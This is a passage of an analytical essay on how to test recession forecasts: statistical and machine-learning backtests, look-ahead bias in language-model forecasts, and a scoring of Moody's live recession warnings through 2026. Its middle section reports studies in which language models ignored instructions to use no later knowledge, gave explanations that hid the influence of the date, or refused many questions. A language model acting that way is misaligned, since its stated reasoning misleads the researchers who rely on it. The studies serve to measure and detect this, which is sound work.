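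The combined model's most impressive result is the rise in its recession probability from 8% at the end of July 2007 to 88% two months later. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues trace the first signs of this rise mainly to housing and the yield curve. But the hard-data model used the same housing and interest-rate series and gave only 21%, so the rise also depended on how the combined model weighted them. The evidence that the combined model gives early warnings comes largely from this one episode. Its probability peaked at 38% in October 2001, a month before that year's recession ended.

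To compare the models overall, the study uses the F1 score, which balances precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

At six months and the 25% cutoff, the combined model scored 0.50, against 0.44 for hard data and 0.35 for soft data. It also led at the 50% cutoff and at horizons of one and three months. Combining the two kinds of data made the forecasts worse at twelve months and the 25% cutoff, where the combined model came last with 0.30, against 0.44 for hard data.

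### What revised data would have added

Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues also ran the hard-data model on the latest revised figures. They scored it by PR-AUC, which is roughly the average precision as the cutoff falls and the model catches more of the target months. A model without skill scores the base rate, 0.14 at six months and about 0.20 at twelve.

| Hard data used | Six months ahead | Twelve months ahead |
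|---|---|---|
| As available at the time | 0.478 | 0.315 |
| With the next month's releases | 0.499 | 0.429 |
| As revised by 2026 | 0.503 | 0.538 |

The same model looks about 70% better at forecasting twelve months ahead when it is tested with figures that nobody had at the time. A researcher who didn't limit the test to the data available at each forecast date would have reported a fairly good one-year forecast instead of a poor one. The difference is small for forecasts six months ahead.

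The combined model's six-month score fell from 0.559 to 0.509 when it used the latest revised figures for the hard data. Better data should not make forecasts worse, so the fall suggests that differences of this size may be little more than noise. Changing the model's settings, such as the type of penalty, moved the same score between 0.47 and 0.60, a wider range than the 0.08 gain from adding soft data. Adding soft data still helped under nearly all of the settings.

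Even this study includes some later information. The newspapers and Fed reports existed at the time, but researchers built the three text measures from them years later. Without those measures, the six-month score fell only to 0.543, so they can't explain much of the result.

The recession dates also leak information, though less visibly. The procedure treats an outcome as known once the forecast period has ended. In January 2008 it could therefore use the fact that a recession had begun within six months of July 2007, although the NBER didn't announce that recession until December 2008. This can't have caused the jump in September 2007, but it may have helped the models keep predicting a recession during 2008. A stricter test would withhold such outcomes until the NBER's announcement.

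Strict tests also tend to contain few recessions, because archives of data vintages start late. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (2023) used 194 vintages of 25 variables, but its test ran from November 2006 to October 2021, so it included only the two recessions in its title. Researchers can test a model on more recessions by going further back, but then they often have to use revised data.

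### On-off signals, Doombot and GDP

*At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* tests forecasts from January 1990 to December 2024, a period that includes four recessions. The archive of its database begins only in August 1999, so the test must have used revised figures for at least the first nine years.

The method replaces each of 122 indicators with an on-off signal. In its basic form,

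$$z_{it} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i x_{it} \le Q_i(\tau) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x_{it}$ is indicator $i$ in month $t$, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if the indicator normally falls in recessions and $-1$ if it rises. $Q_i(\tau)$ is the value that marks off the weakest share $\tau$ of the indicator's history. If $\tau$ were 20%, employment growth would be "at risk" whenever it was in the weakest fifth of its history, whether jobs were shrinking slightly or collapsing. The authors, Billakanti and Shin, set $\tau$ by how weak the indicators had typically been in the recessions of 1960–1989, and then froze it so that later recessions could not influence it. A model such as logistic regression then turns the signals into a probability.

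According to the Philadelphia Fed, where Shin works, these forecasts consistently beat those of standard models and matched or beat XGBoost, with the largest gains around the start of recessions. One plausible reason is that an on-off signal limits the influence of extreme months, so the model has fewer chance patterns in past data to fit.

*Doombot versus other machine‑learning methods for evaluating recession risks in OECD countries*, by OECD researchers, describes a different restriction. The algorithm, Doombot, tries combinations of variables by brute force but keeps only those that fit a coherent economic story. Such a rule might reject a formula in which a credit boom makes a recession less likely. The researchers tested Doombot and several conventional machine-learning methods on 20 countries, moving the forecast date forward step by step, and included a window for the global financial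 crisis. Doombot performed best, and the restrictions tended to improve its forecasts of new data.

This supports the idea that economic reasoning limits overfitting. However, the people who wrote the restrictions knew about the financial crisis, and moving the forecast date can't remove that knowledge. The crisis also hit many countries at once, so the 20 countries are not 20 independent tests.

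Sikand and Zhang's GDP study shows how much a backtest's results can depend on where training stops. When they trained their procedure on data up to 2014, it selected five classifiers. All five signalled the 2020 recession a month after it began, and none gave a false alarm through 2025. When they stopped training in 2004, the procedure selected the single classifier that later gave four false alarms.

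The first result is weak evidence because the only recession in that test was the pandemic one, which almost any rule would have signalled. The second test was harder because it also included the 2008–09 recession. In that test, the classifier signalled recessions an average of 5.5 months before they began, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 months. If those figures cover both recessions, it signalled the 2020 one at least two months early, before the pandemic had hit the US economy, so that early signal could only have been luck.

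*Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* reports the failure and suggests that the behaviour of GDP around recessions may have changed. But it does not test earlier end dates, such as 1984 or 1994, which would have shown whether 2004 was an exception.

### Complex models, simple models and the choice of benchmark

None of these backtests shows that complex models reliably beat simple ones at forecasting recessions. The most impressive score for a complex model came from a test in which the training and test periods overlapped, and in Puglia and Tucker's study the advantage of tree methods disappeared once the months were kept in chronological order. The other results are mixed. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues added squared terms so that their model could respond more than proportionally to extreme values. At six months, this raised the hard-data score from 0.478 to 0.524 but slightly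 lowered the combined score.

The tests do not show that simple models are better, either. Puglia and Tucker chose eight sets of indicators for closer study, and the differences between the six methods were not statistically significant for four of them. With a set of six indicators, a neural network beat every other method, including probit. Puglia and Tucker suspect that the data are too sparse for flexible methods to show an advantage. Their chronological test included only three recessions, so a real advantage could easily have gone undetected.

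The result of a comparison also depends on how much effort went into each method. The at-risk study tuned the penalty in its logistic regression but generally ran XGBoost on its default settings. Puglia and Tucker did not try to improve the design of their neural networks. A method can win because its rival was badly set up, and authors have little reason to put much work into a method they hope to beat.

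A fair benchmark should forecast the same target over the same months, with the same data available. PR-AUC scores from different studies do not meet this condition, because a model without skill would score 0.14 on the San Francisco Fed's six-month target and 0.09 in the at-risk study. The researcher should also choose the benchmark before seeing the results, so that she cannot try several and report the one her model beats by the most.

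Above all, the benchmark should be something a user could rely on instead, such as the yield spread for forecasts a year ahead, or the Sahm rule and the Survey of Professional Forecasters for detecting a recession. Combining the spread with the Conference Board's leading index would make a stronger benchmark. Puglia and Tucker found that adding the index greatly improved accuracy, while further indicators brought no consistent gain.

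The San Francisco Fed study meets most of these conditions, but its benchmark is its own hard-data model, which gave little warning of any of the three recessions. The study provides good evidence that adding soft data improves that model at short horizons. It does not compare the combined model with the yield spread alone or with the professional survey, so it does not show whether the new forecasts are better than those already available for free.

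## Why language models cannot be backtested in the usual way

To backtest a random forest from the end of 1989, a researcher removes all later data and fits the forest again. This is rarely practical with the language model behind a chatbot, because training one is so expensive. Developers train the model on text up to a training cutoff date, and for today's models that text includes many accounts of the recessions of 2008 and 2020. Even if a prompt contains only figures from 2007, the model's response can still reflect what people wrote later. Asking it to "forecast" the 2008 recession therefore tests its recall of the event as well as its ability to forecast. Economists use the term look-ahead bias for accuracy that comes from information that did not exist on the forecast date.

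Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify its tone as optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative. The article contains nothing from after 2007, so the later information comes from the model. The same problem affects researchers who use a language model only to rate the tone of old news and then feed the ratings into an ordinary statistical model. Using a language model to copy a reported number from an article is usually safe, because the right answer doesn't depend on later events.

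Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, we cannot infer from a model's answers what it would have forecast if it had not been trained on text from after the forecast date. For example, suppose that a model with real forecasting skill and a model with none would both call the 2008 recession 95% of the time, because both were trained on text about it. A correct call then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of skill. A wrong call is also hard to interpret, since the model may be reproducing the forecasts of economists at the time, most of whom missed the recession.

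### What models remember

To measure recall, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, for past values of economic indicators. The prompts gave only the indicator's name and the date. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Indicator | January 1990 – September 2023 | October 2023 – February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
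| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The errors were six to ten times larger after the cutoff than before it, although the later period covers only 17 months, or six quarters for GDP. The unemployment figures from before the cutoff were accurate enough to work out when the Sahm rule gave its signals, so a model that can produce them could "forecast" past recessions from memory.

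Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) of the Federal Reserve ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Total Recall?*. The model recalled unemployment and inflation well but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP growth, with a typical error of about one percentage point for the 2010s. Crane and colleagues suggest that the choice of model or prompt may explain why Lopez-Lira and colleagues found better recall. But Claude tracked the business cycle well, which is enough to spoil a recession backtest, because a model can recall that there was a recession in 2008 without recalling how fast GDP fell in each quarter.

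Claude also mixed up data vintages. When Crane and colleagues asked it for GDP growth as first published, its answers resembled a mix of roughly two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. A language model given only the original vintages may still draw on revised figures from its training data.

Claude's knowledge of release dates was also imprecise. For every day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 indicators, and repeated each question ten times. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator cited a figure that had not yet been published. Outdated answers were even more common. When they changed the prompt to discourage outdated answers about inflation, Claude cited unpublished figures more often.

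Crane and colleagues then told Claude to act as a forecaster on a past date, use only what people knew at the time, and forecast one quarter ahead. Its errors for 1995–2019 were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it knew, and about the same as those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Crane and colleagues suspect that Claude's imprecise memory lets later information into the forecasts but also limits how much that information helps, which would make the forecasts "good, but not implausibly good". A backtest with a believable error rate could therefore still be contaminated by later information.

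### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev devised a test in which they give a model the same economic figures under two different dates and compare the answers. This test doesn't require judging whether a forecast is too good.

Fake date test I is meant to detect look-ahead bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. One version is the May 2005 prompt that Kimi-K2 answered with 5.0%. It gives an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002. The other version has the same figures and the same 2002 limit, but gives the date as 15 February 2030 and asks for the interest rate in February 2031. If the model followed the limit, its answers to both versions should have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the model is probably using information about 2005 or later.

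Fake date test II moves the limit forward to the forecast date, so the model may use everything known by 15 May 2005. It tests for what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model asked about 2005 can draw on years of commentary about the economy at that time, but it has no such background for a date after its training. Its accuracy on the past would therefore overstate its accuracy on new forecasts, even if it used nothing from after the forecast date. Crane and colleagues found a sign of this thinner background in Claude's recall errors, which roughly doubled for most indicators in the period leading up to its cutoff. Test II isolates context bias only if the model has passed test I, because look-ahead bias would also make the answers differ.

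Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three leading open-weight models of 2025. They used 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025 and asked for the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth a year ahead. For each date they collected 100 answers with the real date and 100 with the fake one. They then pooled the 200 answers, split them at random into two groups of 100, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference as large as the observed one. No model passed either test for any of the three variables, even after a correction for testing 80 dates.

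Changing the date in the prompt to 2030 had an especially noticeable effect on forecasts for the periods around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. With the real date, the models usually interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts for all three variables. They treated rising inflation as the greater risk when the date was 2030. DeepSeek's explanations often seemed to rely only on the figures in the prompt, so reading them would not have revealed the date's effect.

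These results show that the models didn't obey the instruction, but they don't measure how much the models relied on knowledge of the future. In test I, a model breaks the rule if it draws on events between the limit and the forecast date. Kimi-K2 often did this for November 2008, citing financial stress that any forecaster at the time would have known about. Clear references to events after the forecast date were rare. Qwen3 made one when asked to forecast July 2009 inflation as of August 2008, mentioning the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. It still forecast inflation of 2.1%, when prices fell by about 2% over the year to July 2009, so knowledge of the future doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

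A model could also fail the test because its answers depend on the date itself. To check for this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the limit at August 2025 and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The answers usually changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates, but Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. For data from February 2025, Qwen3's forecasts varied with the date by about as much as the gap in the main test. This could explain some of the failures, but not the large gaps in 2008 and 2020.

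### Recall from the date alone

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory separately for each forecast. They give Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". From the probabilities that it assigns to these words, they calculate its lookahead propensity:

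$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down}).$$

A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means that it reports no memory. On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, symbol and the date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A backtest that gave the model the Kodak headline and asked for a forecast would be unlikely to measure its judgement.

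The average LAP was clearly positive throughout the years covered by the training text and fell to almost zero in 2024, just after the model's December 2023 cutoff. This is strong evidence that LAP measures exposure to the outcomes during training. But it measures how willing the model is to answer, not whether the answer is right, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether memory affects forecasts. They had the model rate news headlines as good or bad for a share price and estimated

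$$\text{return} = a + b\,\text{rating} + c\,\text{LAP} + d\,(\text{rating} \times \text{LAP}) + \text{error}.$$

The estimate of $d$ was positive, which means the ratings predicted returns better where the model remembered more. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the effect of a rating by about a third. In the test that used transcripts of company earnings calls to predict capital spending, the same increase in LAP strengthened the effect by about 12%.

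Well-remembered days may also be days with big news, when any reader of headlines would forecast better. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappears after the cutoff, but LAP hardly varies there, so the test would have little power to detect any effect. More convincing evidence is that the direction the model recalled from the date alone also predicted returns, but only where LAP was high.

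*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applied a similar test to the economy as a whole. Models were given a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether GDP growth had been above or below 2%. Some models whose training text ended before most of the outcomes still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, where random guessing gives 0.5. They could do this by associating certain dates or periods with strong growth. A score of 0.6 is therefore not enough by itself to show that a model remembers the outcomes, and the right benchmark is the score of a model that cannot know them.

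One such benchmark, which switched to a new version each year so that it never had access to the outcome, scored 0.48. Six of seven modern models beat it by more than chance could easily explain. The evidence was too limited to show whether the models had memorized individual quarters or only which years had been strong, but memorizing the years would be enough to cause a problem for a recession backtest.

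### From growth and share prices to recessions

None of these experiments scored recession forecasts. Eliseev and Seleznev came closest, because their models' explanations for November 2008 mention a recession, but the models forecast interest rates, inflation and growth. Lopez-Lira and colleagues and Crane and colleagues tested language models' recall of several data series that the NBER consults or that recession models use. Gao and colleagues studied only company data.

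It seems safe to assume that the bias found in share-price forecasts also affects forecasts of US recessions, where it is probably worse. A share price on an ordinary day may appear in a handful of documents, whereas the dates of the 2008 recession appear in textbooks, news archives and encyclopedias. A model also has to remember only twelve pairs of dates to reproduce the whole postwar record. But the size of the bias in share-price forecasts can't be used to estimate the bias in recession forecasts, because it depends on the model, the prompt and the event.

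### Instructions and hidden dates

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked it about GDP growth in later quarters. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, the model correctly classified whether growth was above 2.5% in 98% of the quarters after 2010, the same accuracy as for earlier quarters. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%.

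When the instruction appeared in the user's message instead, the model refused to answer for most of the later quarters and was much less accurate when it did answer. It may only have been withholding later information, rather than forecasting without it, and its forecasts can't be graded if it refuses most questions. The same kind of instruction also failed in another test. GPT-4o was told in the user's message to use nothing from after the previous day, but it still got the direction of the S&P 500 share index right on 70% of days before its cutoff, against 42% after it.

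Hiding the date and other identifying details is another option, but models can often infer them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from companies' earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified Apple every time and the exact quarter of its calls 93% of the time. It did worse with less prominent companies, correctly naming 31% of the small ones. It could also usually date economic news, naming the right month and year 90% of the time when given about nine undated front-page headlines from a single day's *Wall Street Journal*.

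A language model may recognize the period even when the dates of economic figures are hidden, since few months other than those in late 2008 combined a 1% interest rate with inflation near 4% and growth below 1%. A researcher could remove or disguise more figures, but this would also remove information a forecaster needs.

Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that answers to the 2030 version of their prompt might serve as a fairer backtest, since those answers rarely mention past events from after the limit. They leave this for future work because it would require a model that passes test I, and even such a model might recognise the figures without this showing in its answers.

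### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough solution is to train a separate model for each forecast date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Chatbots also need example questions and answers, and modern examples could reveal later events. So Yan and colleagues built their examples from each year's own documents, using only words from the source document and common connecting words. They still used a modern model to choose the documents, which could have introduced a little hindsight.

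Researchers can measure look-ahead bias by comparing these models. Yan and colleagues had them rate 61,000 sets of company news from 2014 to 2024, with each year's news rated by a model that had seen nothing from that year. They then had the 2024 model rate all of the news. The difference between the two sets of ratings predicted the next day's share price changes, with one standard deviation of the difference corresponding to 0.26 percentage points. Knowledge of the future is a likely reason, since both sets came from the same news and the same kind of model, although the 2024 model may also have learned from better text.

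In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested models they had trained only on text available before a set date. Using these models to interpret financial news produced risk-adjusted investment returns comparable to those from much more advanced models. They concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that task, but stressed that it varies with the model and the application.

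Dated models are much weaker than the systems people ask about recessions. Yan and colleagues' models have 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They scored about 23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Eliseev and Seleznev describe dated models in general as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. A good backtest by such a model would be evidence about that model and perhaps about the approach, but not about the latest chatbot, and a bad one might only mean that the model was too small.

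The annual versions also cover few recessions. The twelve models cover only the one in 2020, while the models by He and colleagues, which start with text up to 1999, cover three. Researchers have trained other models on much older text, including a family with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, a period in which more than a dozen US recessions began. In principle, these would allow a much longer test. But *A Language Model from 1913*, a 2026 paper that surveys them, warns that later information can leak into old collections. It mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800–1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

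### Testing only after the cutoff

A test on events after a model's training avoids look-ahead bias if the model can't look up the outcome online. The model's release date is a safer starting point than its stated training cutoff, which may not be exact. The nowcasting test by Zhao and colleagues took this approach.

A language model's real-time forecasts can be much worse than its backtest results. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026) collected real-time forecasts of US inflation from ChatGPT and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When prompted to forecast as if on past dates, ChatGPT performed about as well as standard benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence that a prompted backtest can mislead, although the gap might come from a lack of recent information as well as from having no remembered outcomes to draw on.

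Testing a language model only on quarters after its training cutoff leaves few outcomes to score. Some researchers report a long backtest and then check that accuracy was similar in a short period after the cutoff, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check has little power to detect memorization. Suppose a model is right in 90% of quarters before its cutoff but would be right in only 75% if it didn't remember any outcomes. It would still get at least nine of ten later quarters right about one time in four, and memory would then appear to have played no part.

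The shortage of test data from after the training cutoff is worse for recessions, because the NBER has dated none since the cutoffs of today's leading models. Tests on U.S. data from that period can so far show only whether a model raises false alarms.

### When a backtest can still be useful

Some researchers think these backtests still have value. Gao and colleagues argue that forecasts need not be discarded, because the amount of memorisation differs between tasks and can be measured. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, likewise argue that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. Memory can also make forecasts worse. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which forecasts from news headlines improved when the researchers hid the company names, apparently because the model's general knowledge of the companies had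 been a distraction.

Arunkumar and colleagues also found that memory of GDP growth did not clearly improve forecasts. They had models rate Federal Reserve documents and added the ratings to a statistical nowcast of growth. Ratings from models whose training data could include the outcome changed the typical error by only a few percent. But the test could reliably detect only changes of about 9% to 13%, so it could easily have missed a real advantage. It covered 2012–2024 but left out the second and third quarters of 2020, which removed nearly all of the recession in that period.

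Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a recall test can prove that a model memorized an outcome, but not that it didn't, because a different prompt might still elicit it. Even so, memory becomes a less likely explanation for good forecasts if several different prompts elicit no recall and the model does no better on date-only questions than a model whose training data predates the answers. A correct forecast can then be some evidence of skill (a likelihood ratio above 1), though weaker evidence than one from a test after the training cutoff.

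This defence is of little use for US recessions, which any modern model has almost certainly memorized. It might work for less familiar ones, such as some of the 153 in An and colleagues' study of 63 countries. A researcher could ask a model whether GDP fell in a given country and year, allow "unknown" as an answer, and backtest only the cases it doesn't recall. Those recessions would tend to be mild or in small countries, so success there would be weaker evidence about the next American recession.

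## AI recession warnings tested by events since 2025

Live forecasts avoid the leaks that spoil backtests, and by December 2026 enough time had passed to judse two prominent AI warnings about the US economy, both from Moody's Analytics. In August 2025 its random forest put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 49%. In April 2026 Zandi announced that the index he had devised with Claude Code was signalling a recession already under way. The data since suggest that neither recession happened, which counts only slightly against the random forest and much more heavily against the index.

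### Where the 49% came from

When Zandi published the 49% reading, he said he expected the economy to avoid a recession, "but not by much". According to Ma, he thought the economy would be most vulnerable in late 2025 and early 2026, when the effects of tariffs and immigration restrictions would peak. A month later the reading was 48%. Ma (2025) reported in *This housing data is the 'most critical economic variable' for predicting recessions* that Zandi said the probability had never been that high without a downturn eventually following.

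That comment is hard to reconcile with a 48% probability. If the probability is calibrated, about half of the months with such a reading should not be followed by a recession within a year. If a recession always followed, either 48% was much too low or the record came from the model's training data.

Moody's has not said whether the model's past readings are in-sample or out-of-sample. The September 2025 slides by DeAntonio and colleagues show the model's probabilities back to 1960, and Zandi (2026), in *The Economic Outlook*, extends the same curve to March 2026. Neither set of slides reports an out-of-sample test. The early part of the curve is almost certainly in-sample, because a forest limited to data from before 1960 would have had only three postwar recessions to train on.

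Pringle (2026), in *Economists are 'loath' to call a recession*, wrote that the curve rose above 50% in 2001, 2007 and 2020, and that a recession followed each time. But no economic data from 2019 could have revealed that a pandemic was coming. If the curve rose before the 2020 recession, the rise was probably a product of hindsight, and if it rose afterwards, it did not forecast that recession.

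### Why a forest's past readings look so clean

A random forest can easily produce a history without false alarms. In the usual design, each tree's random sample contains as many draws as there are past months, and the same month can come up more than once. With $n$ months, the chance that a tree never draws a particular month is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx 0.37.$$

The other 63% of trees were trained on that month and its outcome. If the trees keep splitting until each group contains only months with the same outcome, all of those trees will vote for the actual outcome. A month with no recession after it can therefore get at most about 37% of the votes for recession, even if every other tree is wrong. Such a history could not show a false alarm of 48%, even if the indicators were useless.

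That limit does not apply to a new month, because none of the trees was trained on it. Comparing a live reading of 48% with in-sample readings is therefore misleading. The slides do not show how far Moody's trees split. The limit is looser for trees that stop splitting earlier, but the bias is in the same direction.

Moody's could have rated each past month using only the trees trained without that month. This check is common, but most of those trees would have been trained on neighbouring months of the same episode, so it has the same weakness as the shuffled tests that Puglia and Tucker examined.

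### Which reading to score

Reports of the model's readings in spring 2026 differ.

| Published | Probability of recession within 12 months | Month of the reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 49% | Not given | Ma |
| September 2025 | 48% | Not given | Ma |
| 18 March 2026 | 49% | February 2026 | Pringle |
| 7 April 2026 | 48.6% | Not given | Angelo |
| April 2026 | 45% | Not given | Axios |
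| April 2026 | 40% | March 2026 | Zandi |

The 48.6% is probably the February reading before rounding. The 45% could be a preliminary March figure or come from a different version of the model. A public archive of dated readings would settle this, but outsiders have to piece the record together from news stories and slides.

The March reading also shows why a model should be scored separately from its maker. Zandi wrote in mid-March that it "isn't a stretch" to expect the indicator to pass 50%, because the Iran war had pushed up oil prices, an important variable in the model. The reading for March fell to 40% instead. Employers added 178,000 jobs that month, and this rebound in hiring may have contributed to the fall.

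Moody's charts also mark a "recession threshold", which Pringle puts at 50%, and all six published readings were below it. By that standard the model correctly gave no warning, but by the standard of Zandi's comment it gave a false alarm. Someone who could choose the standard afterwards could claim success whether or not a recession followed. The word "eventually" creates a similar problem because it removes the twelve-month deadline. The fairest way to judge the model is to score the probability it gave for the specified period.

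### None declared and none occurred

The NBER has not announced a recession since the one in 2020, but it can take up to a year to announce that one has begun. The period covered by the August 2025 forecast ended in August 2026, so a recession that began in its final months could easily still be unannounced.

Economic data are more informative here than the lack of a committee announcement. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows annualised GDP growth slowing to 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Growth then exceeded 2% in each of the first three quarters of 2026, reaching 4.3% in the third, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Gross domestic income, which measures the same activity by adding up incomes, grew by 4.4%.

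Unemployment rises in recessions, but it fell from 4.6% in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025) to 4.0% a year later. Advisor Perspectives (2025) tracks four series that many people believe the NBER committee weighs. Its updates show employment near a record high in July 2026 and real retail sales at a record in June, though industrial production was 1.4% below its 2018 peak.

The most doubtful period is late 2025. Growth that quarter was 0.2%, below the 1% low that Zandi had predicted, and a revision as large as the latest one could make it negative. But a single bad quarter followed by steady growth would not normally count as a recession. Zandi deserves some credit for naming the months when the economy would be weakest, but that was his own judgement, since the forest gave no timing within the year.

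The newest figures are less reassuring. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its September and October figures by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker put the three-month average gain at 47,000 jobs, which he said was enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cited a nowcast of 2.9% growth for the fourth quarter.

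A recession could still have begun in November 2026. That would be after the period covered by the August and September 2025 forecasts, but within the period covered by the February 2026 forecast, which runs until February 2027.

### Scoring the 49%

If no recession began by August 2026, the 49% forecast has a Brier score of $0.49^2 = 0.24$, while a forecast of the 15% base rate would have scored 0.02. That looks like a heavy defeat, but the model had given "no recession" a probability of 51%, compared with 85% from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is

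$$\frac{0.51}{0.85} = 0.60.$$

Someone who initially thought the model's 49% and the 15% base rate equally likely to be the better estimate should now give the model's figure a 37.5% chance. A recession would have multiplied the odds in the model's favour by $0.49/0.15 \approx 3.3$.

Readers who relied on Zandi's comment about past readings have more reason to change their minds. If they took it to mean a 95% chance of recession within the year, their ratio is $0.05/0.85$, or about 17 to 1 against.

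The later readings add less new evidence because the periods they cover overlap. If no recession begins by February 2027, treating the readings of August, September and February as separate tests gives a combined ratio of about 0.22. But together they cover only 18 months. If the risk was spread evenly over each year, the ratio for 18 months is $0.60^{1.5} \approx 0.46$.

One outcome also cannot show which forecaster was more skilful. In March and April 2026, Goldman Sachs put the risk of recession at 25% and later 30%, and the consultancy EY-Parthenon put it at 40%. If no recession comes, Goldman Sachs will have the better Brier score because its forecasts were lower, and a recession would reverse the order.

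### What prediction markets were pricing

Prediction markets provide another live comparison, but their prices depend on the deadline and on the rules for settling bets. On 8 November 2026, the odds of a recession that year on the betting exchange Kalshi fell to nearly 0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). With less than two months of the year left, the price mainly reflected traders' confidence that no recession had begun since January. It did not cover 2027, for which Pringle cited the New York Fed's yield-spread model. That model gave a 12.4% chance of a recession before October 2027, slightly below the base rate.

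A market can also settle as "no" because no recession has been declared yet, even if one has occurred. *US recession in 2026?*, a small play-money market, settles as "yes" if the NBER declares a recession covering any part of 2026. If a recession began in December 2026, the NBER might not announce it until late 2027, and a market that had settled as "no" on New Year's Day would be wrong. The rules also count a recession that began in 2025 and continued into January 2026, so the market's price can't be compared directly with a forecast that a recession will begin in 2026.

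### The Vicious Cycle Index

Zandi's index is meant to correct a weakness in the Sahm rule. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can stay low while the job market deteriorates. The index adjusts the unemployment rate for labour-force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. According to Angelo, it compares participation with its five-year average and signals a recession when the three-month average of the adjusted unemployment rate has risen by more than one percentage point over the past year.

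That description leaves some details open. One natural version of the adjusted rate is

$$V_t = 1 - \frac{(1-u_t)\,p_t}{\bar p_t},$$

where $u_t$ is the unemployment rate, $p_t$ is participation and $\bar p_t$ is its average over the past five years. This is what the unemployment rate would be if participation were at its five-year average and the additional people had no jobs.

In March 2026 unemployment was 4.3%, only 0.1 points higher than a year earlier, but participation had fallen by about half a point. If participation fell from 62.5% to 62.0%, with a five-year average of 62.4%, the adjusted rate would rise from 4.0% to 4.9%, close to the nearly 5% that Zandi gave. The fall in participation would account for about 0.8 points of that rise.

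The adjusted rate also doesn't distinguish people who have lost hope of finding work from people who have retired. The product $(1-u_t)\,p_t$ is the share of adults who have a job, so the adjusted rate rises when that share falls relative to recent participation, whatever the reason. Axios reported that participation had fallen even more steeply among older Americans, to its lowest since 2005. Retirement could explain part of that drop, and it can raise the adjusted rate without a recession.

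Zandi wrote on LinkedIn that the index had "nailed every recession since WWII without falsely predicting a downturn". All of that record is in-sample, since he devised the index in 2026 with the full history available. The record also may not cover every postwar recession, because the official monthly participation figures start in 1948. A five-year average is therefore available only from the end of 1952, and a year's change in the three-month average only from early 1954. Unless Moody's used a shorter average for the early years, the index could not have signalled the recession of 1948–49 and could have signalled the next one only near its end.

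The index passed the one-point mark in January 2026 and stayed above it through March. Zandi wrote that if it is triggered, "we are already in a recession". Elsewhere, he acknowledged that today's unusual conditions could make the signal wrong, and he told Axios that he was still experimenting and did not want to put too much weight on it. Sahm doubted that there was a recession but said that such low job creation would normally be alarming.

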